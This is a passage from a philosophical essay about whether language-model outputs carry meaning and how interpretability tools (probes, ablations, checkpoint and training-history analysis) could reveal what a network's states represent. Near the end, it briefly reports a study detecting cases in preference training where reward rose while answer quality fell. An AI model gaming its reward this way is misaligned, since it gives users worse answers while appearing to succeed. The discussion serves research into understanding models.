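A teleosemanticist can agree with them about Sita and still reject the requirement of an intention. Someone who raises a hand may be voting or asking to speak. Millikan says that this depends on which earlier raised hands the new one is modelled on. Sita was thinking of an animal, so her "bat" continues the earlier uses of the word for animals. The chatbot's answer about flying mammals continues those uses too. The answer would probably have been much the same if the training text had never mentioned cricket, but not if it had never mentioned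 the animals.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning is relevant. This is true only of the initial list of numbers for the word. Grindrod explains that the network then adjusts that list according to the surrounding words, so the later states differ. This shows how a new occurrence of "bat" can depend on one set of earlier uses and not the other, though it doesn't show that the states are about animals or cricket.

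Some of a model's sentences may have no definite truth condition. If a model produces "A bat is stuck in the window" without any context, earlier uses of "bat" for the animal and for the sports equipment may have contributed equally to the output. "Malik is quite tall" is also unclear unless something indicates whether we are comparing Malik with other five-year-olds or with adults. Millikan's defenders can accept this, but it doesn't follow that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has no definite truth condition.

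### Relying on other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's outputs can be meaningful by pointing out how much speakers rely on one another to refer to things. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel in fact proved. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she says something false about him. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who already used it for him. Perhaps a model can refer to him in the same way.

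Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must intend to use the name as those people did. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Used this way, the name refers to the aardvark, because its new user doesn't intend to refer to the emperor. They add that a general intention to speak as others do isn't enough, since it wouldn't determine which meaning of "bat" was relevant.

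The aardvark example does show that copying a sound isn't enough. Something must keep the new use consistent with the old one, but it isn't clear that this has to be an intention. The owner of an aardvark called Napoleon will use the name in sentences that are false of the emperor, such as "Napoleon eats termites". If a model continued biographies of the emperor with sentences like that, its loss would be high and training would correct it. Steffen Koch similarly argues that a model's design plays the role that an intention plays for a person. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that a model uses its training text only as data about sequences of words, not as sentences about people. The essay bases this partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence because a model can repeat a common description of itself whether or not it is accurate. Even if the objection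 is right about how models process text, Millikan's test for copying doesn't require the copier to treat anything as a sentence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject a comparison between language models and photocopiers. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because it preserves what Carson wrote. But they imagine a language, English*, that has the same sentences as English with quite different meanings. A model trained on English* would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. However, a photocopier would also produce the same pages from a book in English*, and its copies are still meaningful, so this insensitivity can't by itself make a model's sentences meaningless.

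A better reason to distinguish a model from a photocopier is that a photocopier reproduces sentences somebody wrote, while a model produces new ones, often choosing its words partly at random. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that when Sita hesitates between several ways of answering a question, all of them express the same thing, whereas a model may be choosing between "Sydney" and "Canberra". But if a stationmaster rolls a die to decide which of two timetables to put up, and puts up the wrong one, it is still false, because the die affects which timetable is on the wall but not what it means.

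Stone and Stojnić offer a different argument against requiring a matching intention. A doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse, who carries out a test at four. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor meant something else. So a message's meaning can differ from what its writer had in mind. But the example doesn't show that words can have meaning without any intention behind them, since the doctor did intend to tell somebody something.

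### Causes, predication and design

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever explore theories on which a machine's outputs get their content from the machine's relations to the outside world. Their example is an imaginary credit-scoring system that classifies Lucie as high risk. On one proposal, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, a system can refer to whatever is the main cause of a set of information it received in training.

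But the system must also attribute the property of being high risk to Lucie, which philosophers call predication. Referring to her and to the property is not enough, because a list could do that. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an act counts as predication because its function is to give rise to judgements that guide action. For instance, a loan officer's thought that Lucie is high risk is supposed to lead to decisions about her mortgage.

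Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources for this function in a machine: its designers' intentions, whatever helps the machine "survive", and the purposes of the machine and its users taken together. If a chatbot's answer is supposed to help someone decide which city to fly to, the first and third sources make it fairly easy to count the answer as predication. It is less clear whether the second does, since a chatbot may stay in service mainly because people enjoy talking to it. Cappelen and Dever don't choose between these sources, and they say they are exploring the theories rather than endorsing them.

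Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a name such as "Muhammad" has millions of bearers. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main cause of what a model has learned about the name, then a message about some other Muhammad's credit score would refer to the boxer instead. The phrase "the capital of Australia" raises a similar problem. In the invented training text where 60 percent of the relevant sentences name Sydney, Sydney might be the main cause of what the model learns about the phrase. The phrase would then refer to Sydney, and the popular mistake that Sydney is the capital would be true. To avoid this, "capital" has to get its meaning from how people use it for Paris, Warsaw and other capitals, and then combine with "Australia" by a general rule. Millikan's theory relies on rules of the same kind.

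*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that outputs can be true or false because of what designers intended. A thermostat's display can give the temperature correctly because somebody designed it to do so. If a father and son both called Samuel share an e-mail account, a message from their bank to "Samuel" still refers to only one of them, even if nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Likewise, according to the essay, ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to answer questions with true sentences.

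Stone and Stojnić distinguish chatbots from older systems such as the one that writes the bank's letters. Engineers designed the older systems to express particular information in particular words, but nobody designed the form and content of a chatbot's answers. Stone and Stojnić therefore don't think those answers can get their meaning from the designers' intentions.

The developers can want the chatbot's English sentences to be true only if those sentences already have truth conditions, so the meaning has to come from English. The developers' intention gives the sentences a purpose. If they had built a chatbot to write spoof geography lessons, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would still be false, but producing it wouldn't be a failure.

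### One false sentence

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The table shows what follows from each of the four positions.

| Position | Is the sentence false? | Why? | Has the model made an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grindrod, using Millikan | Yes | The sentence has its ordinary English truth condition, and Canberra is the capital | That depends on its internal states |
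| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, and it isn't true either | No intention gives it a meaning, though the user may read a false one into it | Not by saying something false, since it has said nothing |
| Cappelen and Dever, on the theories they explore | Yes | Outside causes connect the words with things, and the output's function makes it a claim about them | Yes, if attributing a property wrongly is enough for error |
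| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | Yes | The designers built the chatbot to answer truly, and this answer isn't true | Yes, in the sense in which a thermostat's display can be wrong |

The qualification about Cappelen and Dever reflects a dispute among philosophers over whether predication already commits a system to what it expresses. Some think it does. Others point out that people can imagine a red ball without believing there is one, and would require something more before saying that the model had claimed anything.

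If the user believes the answer and flies to Sydney to see the parliament, all four positions allow that the user has made a mistake. They differ more clearly over an answer that nobody reads. Suppose a company runs the chatbot overnight and deletes the results unopened. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, nobody has given the answer even an ersatz meaning, so nothing about it is false. On Grindrod's account, the answer is still false, just as a misprinted timetable is false even if nobody reads it.

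Grindrod's account seems the best of the four at explaining why the sentence is false, because it bases the truth condition on the public language and doesn't require anybody to have planned the answer. But we learn very little about the model from it. The sentence would be false whether the model had a state that wrongly paired Australia with Sydney, had a state that correctly paired Australia with Canberra but overrode it, or had no states with content.

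## How could one find out what a network's state is supposed to represent?

To learn which of these produced the sentence about Sydney, we would have to examine the model's activations, which are only lists of numbers. Researchers can find out what the numbers correlate with and how changing them affects the model. If teleosemantics is right, these findings don't settle what a state represents, because that depends on what the state is for.

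### Reading a state and changing it

To build a network that cleans up grainy photographs, engineers can add random noise to clear photographs and train the network to recover the originals. Its loss is the difference between the restored picture and the original. Researchers might suspect that one vector, a pattern in the network's activations, represents horses.

Researchers can use a probe to test what information a network's activations carry. They run the network on 2,000 photographs that people have labelled "horse" or "no horse", record the activations, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations for 1,600 of the photographs. If the classifier also gets most of the other 400 right, the activations carry information about whether there is a horse.

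This is a weak result, because the photograph carries that information too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) likewise argues that the embeddings a model such as BERT, an early language model from Google, produces for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A powerful enough probe might therefore compute the answer itself. For this reason, researchers usually prefer simple probes, and they often check whether the same type of probe can learn randomly assigned labels. If it can, it may simply be memorising.

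Probes can also succeed by using the wrong information. Kumar and colleagues prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe is likely to rely partly on features unrelated to the concept, even when the right features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Millière and Buckner describe an example from Levinstein and Herrmann, who tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model treated a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They may have learned to detect something like "a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia".

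Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. To test this, researchers change the activation and watch the output. In one method, they remove whatever the probe was reading:

new h = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] × w

Here h is the activation and w is the list of the probe's weights for the numbers in h. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If h is (3, 4) and w is (2, 0), the probe uses only the first number. Then h · w is 6, w · w is 4, and the new activation is (3, 4) − (6/4) × (2, 0) = (0, 4). If the network now restores pictures of horses badly, that is evidence it was using the information. Researchers can also add a vector instead of removing one, or move part of an activation from one input to another.

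Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, point out that the results of intervening on a network's state need careful interpretation. The output may stay the same because the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere, or it may change because the intervention disturbed something else as well.

Suppose the vector passes both tests because it carries information about horses and the network's output depends on it. That still doesn't show what the vector is for. A heart's noise also carries information and has effects, but making noise isn't what hearts are for. Millière and Buckner likewise say the two tests can't distinguish a state that can be wrong from one that is merely a link in a causal chain.

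### A horse vector that fires at a cow

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen argue that researchers who study the insides of networks have run into the disjunction problem. They imagine a vector, like the one above, that is active when a picture shows a horse and sometimes when it shows a cow at night.

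Suppose a vector in a network is active for horses and also for cows at night. It may mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it may mean "horse or cow at night". The second meaning correlates better with the vector's activity, so a researcher who looks for the best correlation will choose it, even if the vector means "horse" and its activity for cows is an error.

Wentworth and Petersen suggest asking what training optimised the vector for, as one would ask what evolution selected a heart for. If training shaped the vector to be active when there are horses, it represents horses even though the result is imperfect. Wentworth says he doesn't necessarily think this is the right approach, but that it at least deals with misrepresentation, which looking for correlations doesn't.

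A reader of the dialogue objects that nothing may have selected against responding to cows at night. If none of your ancestors saw a cow, your response to cows is a side effect of a mechanism that was useful for other animals, but so is your response to the particular horse in front of you. The reader proposes to identify mistakes by later correction rather than past selection. If a friend says, "That was a cow. You can tell from the horns," and you stop making the mistake, then on this proposal your earlier response was a malfunction because it was about to be corrected.

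This resembles the proposal that a trait's function depends on the selection pressure it faces now, and it has the same difficulty with a finished model that nobody will train again. A historical theorist can answer the objection without appealing to the future. The particular horse is new, but it belongs to the kind of thing that explains why the response was useful, and the cow doesn't. This answer assumes that "horse" is the right description of what the earlier successes had in common. If the training photographs contained no cows at night, they fit "horse or cow at night" equally well, and the theorist has to say why the simpler description gives the better explanation.

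Another reader thinks history isn't needed, because a state is mistaken if it leads to false predictions. Suppose you see the cow at night. If you confidently expect a torch to reveal a horse, you are mistaken. But if you expect a brown coat or black and white patches with equal probability, your state may have meant "horse or cow at night". The reader adds that we can mistake a comet for a star even though the difference never mattered to our ancestors' survival.

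This test is useful and easy to apply to the network: give it a grainy picture of a cow at night and see whether it draws a mane or horns. But the test explains the error in one state by the error in another. Your expectation of a brown coat is also a representation, and someone could ask whether it means "brown coat" or "brown coat, or patches at night". With the network, the series of representations ends in a restored picture, which either matches the original or doesn't. But a mismatch is a mistake only if the network is supposed to match the original. If an artist had trained the same network to turn cows into horses, drawing a mane on a cow would be a success.

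The vector may also not be a natural unit. One reader points out that the method used to find it may have missed a better horse detector in the network. Later layers might also correct the vector's mistakes. Another reader asks why training should produce a horse detector at all. A network could recognise every object perfectly with parts that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", as long as it had enough of them in the right combinations. In such a network, the mixed description would be the correct one. What training optimised may give us a reason to prefer one description to another, but it doesn't guarantee that each part of a network has a simple meaning.

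### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas from philosophy into tests that researchers can run. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform some task.
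- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

She tests for information with a probe. To test for use, researchers reduce the model's information about a property, without changing its information about other properties, and check whether performance worsens as expected. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the activation represents that the subject is singular, removing that information should move the probabilities towards 50 percent each. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researchers have probably disturbed its information about tense.

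The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction, by checking whether changing an activation corrects the model's error. In Harding's example, a version of BERT trained to judge grammar wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room." One possible explanation is that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Researchers can test this by changing the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun instead of a verb, while keeping other information the same. If the model then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, that is evidence that the original activation misrepresented the word. If nothing changes, the explanation is probably wrong, at least for that activation.

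The table applies these tests to the horse vector, assuming that the network's task is to recover the original photograph.

| Test | If it means "horse" | If it means "horse or cow at night" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the activations | The probe succeeds, with a few errors | The probe succeeds |
| Remove the vector from pictures of horses | They get worse | They get worse |
| Remove the vector from pictures of cows at night | They get better, because it was wrong | They get worse, because it was right |

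The correction can distinguish the two meanings, which information and use can't do. If removing the vector makes the network draw a better cow, the vector was giving the rest of the network wrong information. Harding's third criterion therefore tests for more than the correlations that Wentworth and Petersen criticise.

But its result depends on the task. Suppose a farmer uses the vector to open a gate for any large animal that needs to come in for the night, and removing the vector leaves the cow outside. By the farmer's standard, the vector was right about the cow. Harding says she stipulates the task to avoid the question of whether models can represent the world independently of human interpretation. She also says that her criteria do little to settle which of several contents a state has. If researchers can't change the information about one property without changing the information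 about another, she thinks it may really be indeterminate which property the activations represent.

Not everyone accepts the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its purposes. Harding includes it because people often study models to explain their failures, and "it took the noun for a verb" is one such explanation. A teleosemanticist has a further reason to keep it, since a state that couldn't be wrong wouldn't be a representation.

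The teleosemanticist also has to replace the stipulated task with one that training gave the network. Millière and Buckner describe a correction test like Harding's, but say it can be used only once a theory has supplied a standard of correctness. For a historical theory, supplying that standard means finding out why training kept the state.

### Finding out why training kept a state

Two models with identical files can have different histories, so no test on the finished file alone can prove what its states are for. Barez and colleagues report a related argument by Naomi Saphra that researchers who study only the final model risk misidentifying the function or origin of what they find. Some developers have released checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at intervals during training. The Pythia models, for instance, come with checkpoints and the text used to train them.

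At each checkpoint, researchers could measure which effects of the horse vector lowered the loss. Suppose that in the training photographs the vector is active for 9,700 horses and 300 cows at night. When the researchers remove it, the loss rises by an average of 0.2 for each horse and falls by 0.5 for each cow. The vector lowers the total loss by 9,700 × 0.2 = 1,940 on the horses and raises it by 300 × 0.5 = 150 on the cows. Training would keep the vector because it helps with the horses, despite the smaller harm on the cows, which supports the meaning "horse". If removing it raised the loss for the cows too, training would keep it partly because of them, and the mixed meaning "horse or cow at night" would be more plausible.

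Removing a vector is a bigger change than gradient descent makes in one step, so it would be better to measure which photographs pushed the relevant weights in which direction. A method called TracIn does something similar for a model's predictions. At each checkpoint, it compares the gradient for a training example with the gradient for a test example. If the two point the same way, a training step on the training example also improves the prediction for the test example. Adding up these comparisons across checkpoints estimates the training example's influence on that prediction.

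A state can be difficult to follow through training. Xu and colleagues (2025), whose work Barez and colleagues describe, found that features begin as noisy activations and become more coherent, but the vectors carrying them keep drifting for some time after their meaning is established. A probe trained at one checkpoint therefore works less well at another. To track features across checkpoints, Xu and colleagues started their analysis of each checkpoint from the results for the previous one.

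### What researchers have found so far

The best-known example dates from 2022, when Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever came next. After "A B C A B", they predict "C". The researchers measured how much a model benefited from a long context by comparing its loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. In the models they studied, this benefit rose sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, at the same time as the induction heads formed.

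To test whether induction heads caused the drop in loss or only coincided with it, the researchers also changed the network's design to make the heads easier to form. Single-layer models, which otherwise never learned to benefit from context in this way, now did, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. This is good evidence that forming the heads lowered the loss. It comes close to showing what the heads are for, though they deal only with patterns in text.

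Barez and colleagues discuss several more recent studies that bear on function:

| Study | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Measured how sensitive the loss was to each attention head's weights during the training of a two-layer model | On computer code, disturbing heads that had memorised common phrases did much less harm than disturbing induction heads |
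| Yin and Steinhardt (2025) | Studied how induction heads relate to the heads behind learning from examples in a prompt | Some induction heads turned into heads of this other type |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) | Divided the changes in loss on single examples among directions in which the weights moved, then grouped examples with similar histories | Models learned some concepts abruptly, though the overall loss showed no sign of it |
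| O'Brien and colleagues (2026) | Trained three models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, filtering the text differently | Filtering could keep a model from acquiring knowledge related to biological hazards |

Wang and colleagues' method comes closest to testing what a component is for, because it measures what the component contributes on one type of text and not another. But it takes a lot of computing, and so far researchers have applied it only to very small models. Yin and Steinhardt's result shows why one checkpoint isn't enough. A head may have gained its influence by copying and now persist because it does something else, as penguins' flippers persist because of swimming. O'Brien and colleagues changed the training data, which gives better evidence of causation than a coincidence in timing does. But they tested whether a model had certain knowledge, not what one of its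 states meant.

Abahana and colleagues (2026) also compared successive checkpoints from training on human preferences, looking for cases where the reward rose while the quality of the answers, as users would judge it, fell. They predicted these cases from signs such as how uncertain the reward model was and how far the language model had moved from its earlier behaviour, with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such cases are useful for studying function because "people approve of this" and "this is a good answer" are no longer interchangeable in them.

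As Barez and colleagues describe them, these studies are about when abilities and components form and what they depend on. None of them involves comparing two possible contents of the same state, which the horse vector would require, but the methods could be adapted. In a forked run, researchers start several training runs from one checkpoint and change one thing in each. They could choose a checkpoint from before the horse vector appeared, then remove all the cows at night from the photographs in one run and all the horses in another. If the vector develops as usual without the cows but not without the horses, it is there because of horses. If it becomes weaker in both runs, the cows helped to produce it.

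The same design could test a state that makes a model say the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The raters would believe this in one run and know it is false in the other. The wall is invisible from the Moon in both cases, so if the state develops only in the first run, the raters' belief explains it.

Such an experiment might show that neither original description was right. Suppose the researchers replace every horse in the photographs with a lifelike statue of a horse, and the vector develops as before. Restoring the picture required only the right shape and colouring, so the training history would fit "something that looks like a horse" better than "horse". The vector would then be correct about a statue but still wrong about a cow at night, if the original photograph was clear enough to show the difference.
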